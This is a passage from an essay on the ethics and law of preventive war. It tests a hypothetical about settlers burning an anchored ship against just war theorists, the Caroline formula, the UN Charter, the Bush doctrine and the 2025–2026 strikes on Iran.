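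Gentili's own examples rested on more than that. He accused the Ottoman Turks and Spain of plotting universal dominion, and wanted Europe to unite against them. Both had already conquered a great deal of territory. He also thought that a war could be just on both sides, because people can rarely see clearly who is in the right. On his view, the crew would be as free to shell the settlement as the settlers would be to burn the ship.

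The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued against Gentili's position in *De Iure Belli ac Pacis* (1625). *Preventive war is wrong* (Reichberg and Syse, 2025) quotes his verdict that a right to attack based on the possibility of being attacked is "abhorrent to every principle of equity", and applies it to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Grotius accepted that a neighbour's growing power could make a war expedient, but not just. In *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, an extract published by Liberty Fund, he requires "moral certainty" that the neighbour has both the forces to injure us and a full intention to do so, and the settlers have no evidence of such an intention.

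Grotius set similar limits for individuals in *Defense of Person and Property*, a chapter of the same book. If a man seizes a weapon, apparently to kill you, you may strike first. If you discover that he is plotting to poison you, you may not kill him, because knowing about the plot may be enough to escape it and you can go to the law. The second reason does not apply to the settlers, who have no law to go to, but they have not discovered a plot either. For uncertain fears, Grotius recommended defensive precautions and trust in divine providence, since nobody can be completely safe.

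He did allow states to act early in some cases. He held that they may punish wrongs as well as prevent them, so they could forestall a distant attack by punishing a wrong the other side had begun but not completed. This may be why the Hoover Institution describes him as permitting preventive war. The exception would not apply to the settlers, who know of no wrong the crew have begun.

Grotius thought you could kill an innocent attacker, such as a sleepwalker who was about to kill you or a soldier who had mistaken you for someone else. He reasoned that the right of self-defence comes from the instinct for self-preservation, not from the attacker's misconduct. Philosophers still disagree about this and have developed rival accounts of liability as a result.

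### What makes someone liable

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), sided with Grotius on blameless attackers. In her most extreme case, a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff towards you. The man will crush you and survive unless you deflect him, which will kill him. Thomson thought you may deflect him because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though he has done nothing.

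McMahan holds that a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. The falling man is not responsible for his fall, so he is not liable. But McMahan has argued that a careful driver is liable if her well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian, because she chose to do something she knew could endanger people.

Kimberly Kessler Ferzan sets a higher standard in *Culpable Aggression* (2012) by basing liability on culpable conduct, so the careful driver keeps her right not to be killed. David Rodin also emphasizes fault. He holds that people like the falling man keep their immunity, but an attacker acting under duress loses it. *War and Self Defense*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds that he struggles to separate the innocent attackers who keep their immunity from those who lose it.

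Thomson and Ferzan wrote mainly about attacks already under way, so some of their answers in this table are extrapolations.

| B's situation | Posing a threat (Thomson) | Responsibility for a threat (McMahan) | Culpable conduct (Ferzan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has formed no plan | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Has a plan but has not acted on it | Not yet liable | Liable | Probably not liable until it acts |
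| Will become dangerous through no fault of its own | Not liable until it endangers A | Not liable | Not liable |
| Is attacking now because of a blameless mistake | Liable | Liable if responsible for the risk | Not liable |

None of the three accounts makes B liable if it has formed no plan. As far as A knows, that is the crew's situation.

The accounts differ most over whether someone who has only planned an attack may be killed. In the main example in McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, an illness will leave you completely paralysed in about a week, and an old enemy tells you he will kill you then. You overhear him discussing the plan with a confederate and find the details in his diary, but he persuades the police that you are delusional. Only one hospital can keep you alive, so you cannot hide. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now. He thinks the same even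 if your enemy has only formed the intention and made no preparations, provided that you know about the intention and have no other defence.

His reason is that the enemy has made it much more likely that someone will wrongfully kill you. One of you must now bear the harm, and it should be the person responsible. In his later chapter, McMahan extends this to someone who is still deliberating about a murder and has raised the victim's risk from almost zero to 10%. He asks why an innocent person should have to bear that risk. But nine in ten such people would never commit the murder, and killing them all seems a harsh penalty for considering it.

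A person may also become dangerous without being responsible for it. McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose rare genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. The boy torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no crime. McMahan denies that he is liable, even though the evidence against him is much stronger than most people would have against a deliberating murderer. Liability requires that a person has done something, if only in his mind, and a prediction about what the boy will do doesn't meet that requirement.

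### The soldiers who would do the fighting

Philosophers disagree about whether such cases can be extended to war. Rodin argued in his book that defensive war does not rest on the principles of individual self-defence. *War and self-defense*, a critique of his argument, replies that it can rest on them. If it does, a state that wants to wage preventive war has to explain why each person it kills is liable to be killed.

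McMahan thinks this is usually impossible. The leaders who plan an aggressive war may be liable, but a preventive war would mainly kill soldiers, who may be in their barracks, unaware of the plan. Most of them are in the same moral position as the boy. They would probably take part in an unjust attack if ordered to, but they have not yet done anything to bring one about.

A defender could say that soldiers make themselves liable by being ready to obey orders. McMahan rejects this as far too permissive. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most people proved willing to inflict unjust harm when an apparent authority told them to, so this standard would make most people liable. McMahan finds it more plausible that volunteers share responsibility, because they committed themselves to fight when they enlisted, and their government's plan now depends on that commitment. Even then, conscripts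 would have very little responsibility, and soldiers due to leave before the attack would have none.

In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), Seth Lazar showed that these degrees of responsibility make it hard to settle who is liable to be killed. If a little responsibility is enough to make a soldier liable, many civilians who support the war effort are liable too. If liability requires more, many soldiers are not liable, and it becomes hard to fight even a defensive war without wronging them.

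Traditional just war theory treats combatants as legitimate targets because they threaten others. It also treats a military base as a legitimate target, but McMahan points out that soldiers asleep on a base in peacetime are not threatening anyone. Traditional theorists must either stop regarding these soldiers as legitimate targets or find a different explanation of why soldiers may be attacked.

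The same problem would arise on the ship even if A's worst fears were true. Suppose the captain and three officers have secretly decided to shell the settlement at dawn. Under McMahan's account, those four are liable. Firing on the ship would also kill thirty-six people who know nothing about the plan, including a cook who signed on for the wages.

McMahan still thinks preventive force can be just, especially if the other side has already committed a related offence. He imagines a violent husband who holds his wife captive for two days before he leaves for a year of military duty. The captivity alone would not justify killing him, but he has become increasingly menacing, and she reasonably believes her life is in danger. McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep, because the captivity makes him liable and the danger to her life makes killing him proportionate. Cheating on his taxes would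 not have made him liable, because it has nothing to do with the danger.

McMahan suggests that if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, its breach of the 1991 ceasefire agreement might have made it liable to preventive action. The settlers might have a comparable case if the crew were holding a settler captive on board, but simply anchoring offshore is not an offence.

McMahan's best example of justified prevention between states is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. An official Iraqi newspaper had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and bombing it once it was active would have released radioactive material. Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. McMahan wrote that nobody was hurt, although other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Even so, Israel was trying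 to destroy a building, whereas the settlers would be burning a ship in order to kill the crew asleep inside.

### Conspirators and states

Philosophers usually reply to defenders of preventive war that the target has not done anything yet. Rodin explained in an interview with Gildea, in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, that people start with equal rights not to be killed by each other, and that this changes only if one of them does something wrongful. He imagines that you are having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man. You can see the husband going through some papers that include a letter revealing the affair. You are almost certain that he will try to kill you when he finds it, but Rodin thinks you may not kill him while he is still looking.

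Rodin's objection does not apply to every future attack. He would let you use force today against someone who had started a machine that would kill you in a year, if that were the only way to stop it. That person has already begun a wrongful attack, whereas the husband has only looked through some papers.

Dipert instead attributes most intuitions against preventive war to problems of knowledge. McMahan partly agrees, and says that an infallible "intentionometer" would profoundly change the moral status of preventive defence. But the case of the jealous husband counts against the view that only knowledge matters, because killing him still seems wrong even though the example stipulates near certainty. It may seem wrong partly because readers cannot really believe the stipulation, or because they wonder why you don't leave the house. Still, the case of the boy with the dangerous genes suggests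 that something besides uncertainty is involved, since few people would think he had lost his rights.

Criminal law appears to offer the defender a better argument. Police can arrest conspirators long before they commit the planned crime, so perhaps states may stop other states that are conspiring against them. Rodin told Gildea that some people who defended the 2026 war against Iran reasoned this way. Iranian leaders had expressed hostility to the United States, and Iran had enriched uranium, so the country seemed to have declared an intention to attack and begun to prepare.

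Rodin answers with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If intending an attack and preparing for it are wrongful enough to justify force, then a state that adopts a policy of preventive war and prepares to carry it out gives its rivals the same justification. A rival's preparations could then be defensive, which would remove the first state's reason for attacking. Gildea suggested that one side might be in the right because the other had started it. Rodin replied that when two suspicious states respond to each other's preparations, it is very difficult to say which one started it.

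That is a good reply about long rivalries, but it does not show that every plan to stop a conspiracy is itself a conspiracy. Police who plan to arrest bank robbers differ from the robbers because the police plan depends on the robbers' wrongdoing. If B secretly planned an unprovoked massacre and A then planned to prevent it, only B's plan would be unjust.

Rodin's paradox does much more damage to premise 5, under which A would plan to destroy parties that had not conspired at all. The settlers are the only people on the island known to be planning a killing. If a sailor woke and shot the six people approaching with pitch and torches, he would be defending the ship against an unjust attack, and he would be justified under every account in the table.

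The analogy with the law also supports less than the defender needs. Police may arrest conspirators, who then get a trial, but they may not burn down the house where the conspirators are sleeping. States have no police to call, and McMahan's paralysis case suggests that killing a known conspirator may be permissible when the police fail. But A would first have to know of a conspiracy. Rodin wanted evidence that Iran had nuclear weapons or was very close to getting them, and that it was very likely to use them. He did not think such evidence existed.

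### Mistakes made in good faith

So far, whether B is liable has depended on facts that A may not know. If the captain has secretly decided to attack, McMahan's account makes him liable tonight. The settlers would not wrong him by killing him, even if they were only guessing. The facts would justify the killing even though the settlers' evidence did not.

Convincing evidence of hostility can also be misleading. Suppose a settler on watch sees a man run at her out of the dark, shouting and pointing something long at her. She shoots him dead. He turns out to have been carrying an oar and calling for help for a sick shipmate. Her evidence would have convinced almost anyone that he was attacking.

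If her evidence justified the shooting, she did nothing wrong, but if it only excused her, she wronged the man without deserving blame. In that case he had a right to defend himself, and the settlement owes his family some compensation. Excuse seems the better description, because he did not lose his right to live by running for help. Grotius made a similar distinction when he wrote that people do many things "without right and yet without guilt" because of unavoidable ignorance.

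The case would be different if the man had pointed an unloaded musket at her to frighten her. McMahan discusses a bluffer like this, whose victim reasonably believes the threat and begins to defend himself. The victim may still be only excused, but the bluffer is mainly responsible for one of them having to suffer. McMahan therefore denies that the bluffer may fight back, unless the victim's response is out of proportion to the apparent threat.

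In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021), Renée Bolinger argues that some reasonable mistakes do not violate the victim's rights. People have to share the risk of unjust harm fairly, and they do this partly through social signals. Everyone knows that pointing a gun signals an attack, and nearly everyone can avoid doing it. Someone who points one anyway may have little ground for complaint if another person responds as if attacked.

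This is the most promising way to turn A's reasonable fear into a justification, but it depends on what counts as a signal. It would be unfair to treat something as a signal of attack if innocent people could not reasonably avoid it. Bolinger's earlier *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017) concerns racial bias in defensive killing, where a person's appearance can frighten others although he has done nothing threatening. If every ship in these waters carries guns, the crew cannot go unarmed without exposing themselves to pirates. They also share no language or customs with the settlers, so they could not know what the settlers would take as a signal.

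Lazar's *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the person was innocent. If there is a 1% chance that the crew are hostile, the settlers would be taking a 99% risk of killing people who meant no harm. Even if scouts caught a party measuring the walls, which raised the probability of hostility to 34% in the earlier example, that risk would still be 66%.

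The settlers may reasonably be afraid, since the guns could kill them all. But fearing what someone might do is different from believing that he will do it, and the woman on watch had evidence for that belief. Fear might partly excuse settlers who panicked, but it is less of an excuse for people who spent the evening discussing a plan and mixing pitch. In any case, an excuse reduces blame for something already done, and the settlers want to know whether they may do it.

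### Killing the innocent to prevent something worse

The defender can accept that the crew still have a right not to be killed but argue that the danger overrides it. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, and it is the strongest remaining argument for burning the ship. Many people who would stop the surgeon would let someone kill one innocent person to save a million.

McMahan sets demanding conditions for justifying the deaths of people who are not liable by the lives saved. If their deaths are a side effect, those saved must outnumber those killed. If the killing is intended, those saved must substantially outnumber them, and the attacker must discount the number of lives it hopes to save to reflect uncertainty. In practice, he thinks, only preventing a nearly apocalyptic harm could justify a preventive war this way.

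He does not give a ratio for "substantially", but the island figures can show what different ratios would require. Suppose A must save k lives for each innocent life it takes, which gives the crew's deaths more weight than A's own. There are 300 settlers and 40 crew, A expects to lose one torch-bearer, and a 5% chance that the strike fails and destroys the settlement amounts to another 15 expected deaths. If a hostile crew would all be liable, their deaths count only if they are peaceful, so A may strike when

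300p > 16 + 40k(1 − p)

If even a hostile crew would know nothing of the captain's plans, all forty deaths count either way, and the right-hand side becomes 16 + 40k.

| Lives A must save for each innocent life taken (k) | Threshold if a hostile crew would all be liable | Threshold if the crew would know nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 43% | 72% |
| 10 | 59% | Over 100% |

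People who condemn the surgeon think that saving five lives does not justify intentionally killing one, so their thresholds are above 43% or 72%. Catching the party at the walls would not be enough. To raise the probability of hostility from 1% to 72%, the settlers would need evidence about 255 times as likely from a hostile crew as from a peaceful one.

The argument is weaker still between parties of equal size. If the ship carried 300 people, the threshold at one life for one would be 53% if everyone in a hostile crew would be liable. If the crew would know nothing of the hostility, the threshold could not be met, because A would be killing as many innocent people as it could hope to save. This weakens the case for striking the civilizations in *The Dark Forest*, since most of their people have no part in deciding whether to attack anyone. If the danger extended to many more people than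 the settlers, these thresholds would be lower but, as with the strike threshold, never below the chance that the strike itself brings on the catastrophe.

A must also have no milder way to protect itself. In his conversation with Gildea, Rodin gave the example of a very fast runner, who should escape from a slow attacker instead of killing him. He made the same point about Iran, arguing that war was not the only way to stop it from getting a bomb, because the nuclear agreement negotiated under President Obama had limited enrichment and allowed inspections.

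This requirement is stricter when the people A would kill are innocent, because A may not shift the burden of the danger onto them just to spare itself inconvenience. It also means that killing counts as saving only the lives that would be lost under the less harmful alternative. Suppose that if the settlers moved inland, only ten people would die in an attack. The fire would then save at most ten more lives than moving would, while killing forty, so it would fail the lesser-evil test even if the attack were certain. Losing their houses and a harvest by moving would be a serious hardship for the settlers, but it would not justify killing forty people who had done nothing.

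Even if A met all these conditions, it would wrong the crew by killing them. They would have kept their rights, so A would owe them compensation, just as a hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard owes the owner for the door. But the crew would be dead, so A could compensate only their families, if it could find them.

### Quarantine and preventive detention

Societies already restrain some people because of what they might do. During outbreaks of plague, Venice made arriving ships wait forty days, which is where the word "quarantine" comes from. The sailors had done nothing wrong, and many were healthy, but the city could not tell which ones were carrying the disease. The settlers are in a similar position, except that they are considering killing the other party rather than detaining it.

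McMahan thinks it may be permissible to quarantine the boy with the dangerous genes for life if nothing less would protect other people. This would not be a punishment, because the boy has done nothing to deserve one. It would wrong him, and society might have to go to great lengths to make his life as normal and happy as possible. McMahan denies that society could kill the boy instead, even if that were more likely to protect people, but allows that killing him might be proportionate if it were the only way to save his future victims.

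Preventive detention of responsible adults is harder to defend, because they can still decide not to commit the crime. As McMahan notes, the law often avoids the problem by making preparation a crime, so that the state can imprison someone for what he has already done. Ferzan, in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011), defends restricting people's liberty before they commit a crime, but only if they have culpably taken steps towards one. She would therefore not allow the state to restrain someone merely because it could not rule out that he was dangerous.

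Quarantine can be justified on much weaker evidence than killing because it takes much less from the people it restrains. Suppose the settlers could hold the crew for a month without danger to either side, and everyone on the island and the ship has about forty years to live. Holding forty people for a month takes about 3.3 years of liberty in total, while the settlement stands to lose 12,000 years of life. Even if A counts each year of the crew's lost liberty as heavily as five years of its own people's lives, the month is worthwhile if the chance that the crew is hostile is more than about 0.14%. The settlers could also use the month to learn about the crew, then release them with an apology and some supplies.

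The settlers cannot safely hold forty armed people. Any attempt might start the fight they fear, and if the chance of that were 5%, a 1% chance of hostility would no longer justify the attempt. But the lack of a milder option does not make killing permissible, just as a town without an isolation hospital may not kill the travellers it would have isolated.

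## Imminence and the line between prevention and aggression

States have their own rules about striking first, and the best-known formula comes from a case that resembles the settlers' plan. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were camped on an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was carrying supplies to them. A Canadian force crossed to the American shore at night, drove off the people on board, set the ship on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died in the attack.

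In April 1841, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, told the British that they had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". They also had to show that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lawyers draw three requirements from his letter: the force must be necessary and proportionate, and the danger must be imminent.

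Britain accepted the formula and insisted that the raid had met it. *The Merits of the Case* quotes a historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements, but adds that many others believe it did. According to *The Caroline*, a study of the affair, waiting would probably have been the best option, because the rebels would have had to invade in midwinter under a notorious drunkard and Britain could have pressed the United States to enforce its neutrality laws. Still, the raiders knew that the ship was supplying people who had taken up arms against them, while the settlers know nothing like that about the crew.

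### What the UN Charter allows

When Webster wrote, international law put few limits on a state's right to go to war. The United Nations Charter of 1945 imposed a general ban on the use of force. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. The Council can also authorize force.

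Lawyers disagree about how early the right of self-defence begins. Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026) reports three readings described by Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law. Many states in the Global South prefer the strictest, which follows the words of Article 51 and requires a state to wait until an attack has occurred. Other states, including the United States, allow anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. The third reading, preventive self-defence, would also cover distant or hypothetical threats. Milanovic says virtually all states and legal experts reject it because it would let a state strike whenever it perceived a remote danger.

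If the settlement and the ship were both states, the readings would give these answers:

| What A knows | Only after an attack | Against an imminent attack | Against a distant threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew has fired on the settlement | May use force | May use force | May use force |
| The gunners are loading and taking aim | Must wait | May use force | May use force |
| The captain has decided to attack next month, and only a strike tonight can stop him | Must wait | Disputed | May use force |
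| The ship is at anchor and its purpose is unknown | Must wait | Must wait | Depends on how remote a threat may be |

Only the reading that nearly everyone rejects could let the settlers burn the ship.

### Nearness in time and the last chance to act

Lawyers disagree about the captain's plan for next month because they use "imminent" in two senses. In the narrow sense, an attack is imminent when it is about to happen. In the wider sense, as Milanovic explains it, the attacker must have the intent and the capability to attack, and the defender must have reached its last opportunity to prevent the attack.

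The wider sense gives a better answer in some cases. For example, it would let McMahan's patient act before paralysis leaves him unable to defend himself. Nearness in time seems to matter mainly because the defender usually has better evidence by then, as Dipert noted, and fewer milder ways to stop the attack. If A could be sure a month earlier that the attack was coming and that nothing milder would stop it, the date of the attack would matter little.

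But outsiders can check whether an attack is near more easily than whether A has one last chance to prevent it. They can photograph troops massing at a border, whereas a claim about the last chance depends on A's own forecasts of what B will do and what A will still be able to do about it. A government that wants a war can nearly always produce a forecast in which waiting another year would be too late.

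The wider sense also keeps the requirement of intent, which is easy to forget when discussing windows. As the earlier models showed, a closing window does not make an attack any more likely. People can also easily mistake the best chance to attack B for the last chance to stop B from attacking. Tonight is a good time to burn the ship because the crew are asleep and the water is shallow, but neither fact is evidence of whether the crew would ever fire on the settlers.

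### Walzer's three tests

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer complained that Webster's formula was too strict because it would allow little more than a reflex, a blow struck after a state had seen the attack coming but before it landed. He proposed that a state may strike first if its enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure it and is actively preparing in a way that makes this intent a real danger, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk.

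Walzer considered Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 a clear case of a justified first strike. In the preceding weeks, President Nasser had expelled the UN peacekeepers, moved his army into the Sinai desert and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He had announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Waiting was dangerous because Israel relied on reservists who could not stay away from their jobs for long, while Egypt could leave its regular soldiers on the border.

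Yet Egypt may not have been about to attack. Walzer himself thought Nasser probably hoped to win without a war. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was really going to attack, and that "we decided to attack him". American intelligence had judged that Israel could defend itself even if its neighbours attacked on every front, which makes it less clear that waiting would have been disastrous. Chris Brown's *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003) mentions another possible justification, that closing the straits was tantamount to declaring war. On that view, Israel was responding to something Egypt had already done.

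Walzer's tests require evidence of hostility but not certainty, so a state that meets them may still start a war that would otherwise never have happened. Nasser's threats and troop movements were evidence of hostility because an enemy that meant harm would be far more likely to make them than a neighbour that did not.

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 fits the tests less well. Iraq had been formally at war with Israel since 1948, so there was some evidence of hostile intent. Waiting also carried a risk, since Israel could not safely have bombed an active reactor. But Iraq was not actively preparing an attack. It would have had to finish the reactor, make a bomb from its products, find a way to deliver it and then decide to use it against a country that could retaliate.

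The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, rejected premise 5. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American position at the time. The United States found no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

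McMahan may still be right that the strike was morally justified, but it is less clear whether the attack made Israel safer. Iraq then secretly built a larger nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why the rule may be stricter than good judgment

A good rule can give the wrong answer in a particular case, so someone can think Israel was right to bomb Osirak without concluding that the law is wrong. An experienced driver at an empty crossroads may be able to see that it is safe to drive through a red light. But a law that allowed drivers to do this whenever they judged it safe would also allow it when they judged badly.

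Suppose twenty governments each conclude, after honest study, that a neighbour will attack unless they strike first. Five of them are right. There will be twenty wars if the law lets them all strike, and five if it lets none of them strike. Forbidding the strikes therefore does less harm overall, unless a war that starts with the neighbour's attack is more than four times as bad as one that starts with a first strike. The five governments that were right would have done better to strike, but none of the twenty can tell whether it is one of them.

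The rule also affects how many attacks states have to fear. Shue argues that a widely accepted ban on using force first helps keep states out of the Hobbesian trap. He quotes the legal philosopher David Luban, who wrote that a doctrine of preventive war "makes rival states into potential threats to each other" and then permits both to attack.

Shue admits that such a ban would not make the world safe, because it would not stop a state that attacks out of greed or hatred.

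A ban on preventive war can even help a state that needs to strike first. Brown argues that other countries are less likely to misread a preemptive attack if the attacker has always rejected preventive war. A government that regularly attacks remote threats will find it harder to persuade others that the danger was immediate this time.

Brown mainly doubts the institutions behind the rule. In a well-governed world, a state that feared its neighbour could take its evidence to an impartial body with the power to act. The Security Council falls short of this because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution and none is likely to be fair-minded. Brown therefore accepts that a state in extreme danger will have to judge for itself whether an attack is imminent, but he would require it to explain its reasons publicly and seek wide approval. He gives the example of NATO's bombing campaign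 over Kosovo in 1999. The Council never authorized the campaign, but it rejected a motion to condemn it by twelve votes to three, which gave NATO a claim to legitimacy.

Brown recommends defence and containment against more distant threats, since a state that tried to eliminate every possible threat would commit itself to endless war. But containment can also do harm. He pointed out in 2002 that ordinary Iraqis were the main victims of the sanctions on their country, and he thought their suffering was a better argument for removing Saddam Hussein than any threat from his weapons.

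### The Bush doctrine

The US National Security Strategy of 2002, published a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made the most influential case for loosening the rule. It argued that the United States could no longer rely on responding to attacks, because terrorists and "rogue states" might be impossible to deter, could strike without warning and might use weapons that killed enormous numbers of people. It claimed a right to act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". President Bush went further in a television interview in February 2004, saying of threats that "it's too late if they become imminent".

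This argument has some merit. Webster's formula suits an enemy whose army takes weeks to assemble, but hijackers give no such warning. *The "Bush doctrine"*, written as President Obama took office, argued that even critics of the Iraq war should want to keep preventive war as an option.

However, the strategy stressed uncertainty about the time and place of an attack, which is a much smaller problem than uncertainty about whether there will be one. A government that has discovered a bomb plot may not know the date, but it knows what the plotters want. Neta Crawford, in *The Slippery Slope to Preventive War* (2003), accepted that there was strong evidence that al-Qaeda wished to harm Americans, but objected that the strategy assumed the same of rogue states.

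Crawford would allow a first strike on four conditions. The state must be defending its people's lives, not its wider interests. It must have strong evidence that an attack is inevitable and likely within days or weeks. The strike must be likely to reduce the danger, and measures short of force must be unlikely to work in time. To judge intent, she would ask whether the other side has recently harmed the state or said it soon will, and whether it is moving its forces into position to do so. Secrecy is not enough to show hostile intent, because a frightened country may be hiding the weapons it needs to deter an attack.

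Her example is 11 September. If the United States had known of the plot, it could have justified arresting the hijackers but not invading Afghanistan before the attacks, because a preemptive strike should go no further than removing the immediate danger.

The condition about lives matters because powerful states tend to take a broad view of what counts as defending themselves. Crawford quotes a 2001 Pentagon review that listed "access to key markets and strategic resources" among America's enduring interests. If a state may strike first to protect all such interests, it will find possible threats almost everywhere.

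The United States based its legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 on the argument, as Just Security points out, that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire resolution, rather than on the doctrine. Apparently even the government that had announced the doctrine did not expect it to persuade other countries' lawyers.

### Luban's exception for rogue states

In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) rejected a general right of prevention because it would make wars too frequent and too routine. But he thought a narrower right, against rogue states alone, could be defended. He defined a rogue state as one that is militaristic, has an ideology that favours violence, has a record of acting on it, and is building up the means to pose a serious threat. An attack by such a state may be years away, but Luban thought it could be so probable that the threatened state should treat it like an imminent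 one.

He also limits the kinds of threat that count. In Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the paper's central sections, he excludes threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living. He also excludes threats made grave by something other than the target's deliberate actions, because counting them would justify too many wars.

This is the best argument for loosening the rule, because it depends on evidence about B. Suppose the three signs, a hostile ideology, past attacks on others and the capability to attack, were independent. On the invented figures used earlier, they would together be 48 times as likely in a hostile party as in a peaceful one, and would raise the probability of hostility from 1% to about 33%. But states with violent ideologies tend to be the ones that attack their neighbours, so the signs are not independent and the probability would be lower. Luban's exception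 would not help the settlers, because they have seen only the guns.

Shue's reply concerns who would decide. Even a state already determined to attack might become desperate if threatened. The threat also has to be unmistakably limited to such states, or it will frighten others into attacking. In practice, he observed, a rogue state was any government the Bush administration called one at the time. He knew of no evidence that Iraq, Iran or North Korea was unconditionally committed to attacking the United States.

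Officials could also add reasons after the fact. When nobody found Iraq's alleged weapons, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said the real issue was Iraq's capability, and mentioned the "coterie" of scientists Saddam had kept. Shue guessed that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

### Review before and after

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) tried to address the question of who decides whether preventive force is justified. They proposed letting states use it against grave dangers if they first presented their evidence to the Security Council and accepted an impartial investigation afterwards. If the Council blocked a proposal, its supporters could take it to a coalition of democracies. A government found to have exaggerated the danger would face penalties, which would give governments a reason to be honest and careful.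 After invading Iraq, for example, the United States and Britain would have had to answer for the weapons that were never found.

Steven Lee objected that the procedure did not address the main moral problem, which is how a state can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. Anyone who defends preventive force has to explain this, and he thought Buchanan and Keohane had not. A hearing could improve A's evidence but could not make B guilty of anything. If McMahan is right that a person can become liable by planning an attack, a hearing that uncovered a plan could partly answer Lee's objection. A hearing could not do this for a party with no known plan.

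Lango notes that Buchanan and Keohane included traditional just war principles in their framework but did not consider how to formulate them. The reviewers would therefore have to decide for themselves, for example, how probable an attack must be. Penalties imposed afterwards would also do little for a target that had already been eliminated.

In 2004, a United Nations High-Level Panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan considered the same problem in a report on threats to world security. The panel accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. For threats that were real but not imminent, such as a hostile country acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, it said that states should take their evidence to the Security Council, which could authorize preventive action. It opposed letting states take such action alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow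 all".

The panel added that if the Council said no, there would "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment. This is true only if a threat also counts as "imminent" when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. If "imminent" just means near in time, an attack could be years away while A's only chance to prevent it ends next week. The panel's answer to premise 4 therefore depends on what "imminent" means, which the panel did not define.

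Others thought the panel had allowed too much. Byrne, reviewing the essay collection *Preemption*, quotes the judgment that the panel was right to emphasize tackling the causes of conflict but "unwise to promote a doctrine of preventive uses of military force". In practice, the panel's proposal did not change the law, since the Charter already allowed the Council to authorize force against a threat to the peace.

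### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister, told the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* that the threat was "existential and imminent". They cited intelligence that Iran had accelerated secret work on a bomb, and an Iranian plan to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, and less than a month before the attack its supreme leader had called Israel a cancerous tumour that "must be eradicated". Danon and Sa'ar called the attack a last resort and "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

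On 22 June 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. It reported the strikes to the UN Security Council as collective self-defence of Israel (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, 2025).

Israel had a far better case than the settlers do. Iran's leaders had repeatedly declared their hostility, supplied weapons to groups fighting Israel, and attacked it directly, so Walzer's test of intent is largely met. The dispute is mostly about preparation and time. Milanovic concluded within hours that the operation was almost certainly illegal, because Israel had produced no evidence that Iran was about to attack. Israel's phrase about the last window also referred to Iran acquiring a weapon, which Iran would still have had to decide to use.

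Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) agrees with Milanovic that international law gives no right to preventive self-defence, but defends the operation on the ground that Israel and Iran were already at war. Groups backed by Iran had been attacking Israel since October 2023, Iran had attacked it directly in April and October 2024, and Iranian commanders were threatening to do so again. On this account, a state already at war does not need a new justification for each attack, though its attacks must still be necessary and proportionate.

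Milanovic replied that lawyers should judge the attack by the purpose Israel's leaders had given for it, which was to prevent the future use of nuclear weapons. The article also acknowledges that the timing reflected Iran's weakened air defences, the defeat of its ally Hezbollah, and the end of President Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations. These conditions made June a good time for Israel to attack, but they don't show that an Iranian attack was imminent.

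### The war of February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) reports that they carried out almost nine hundred strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its military command. American officials gave several justifications over the next two months.

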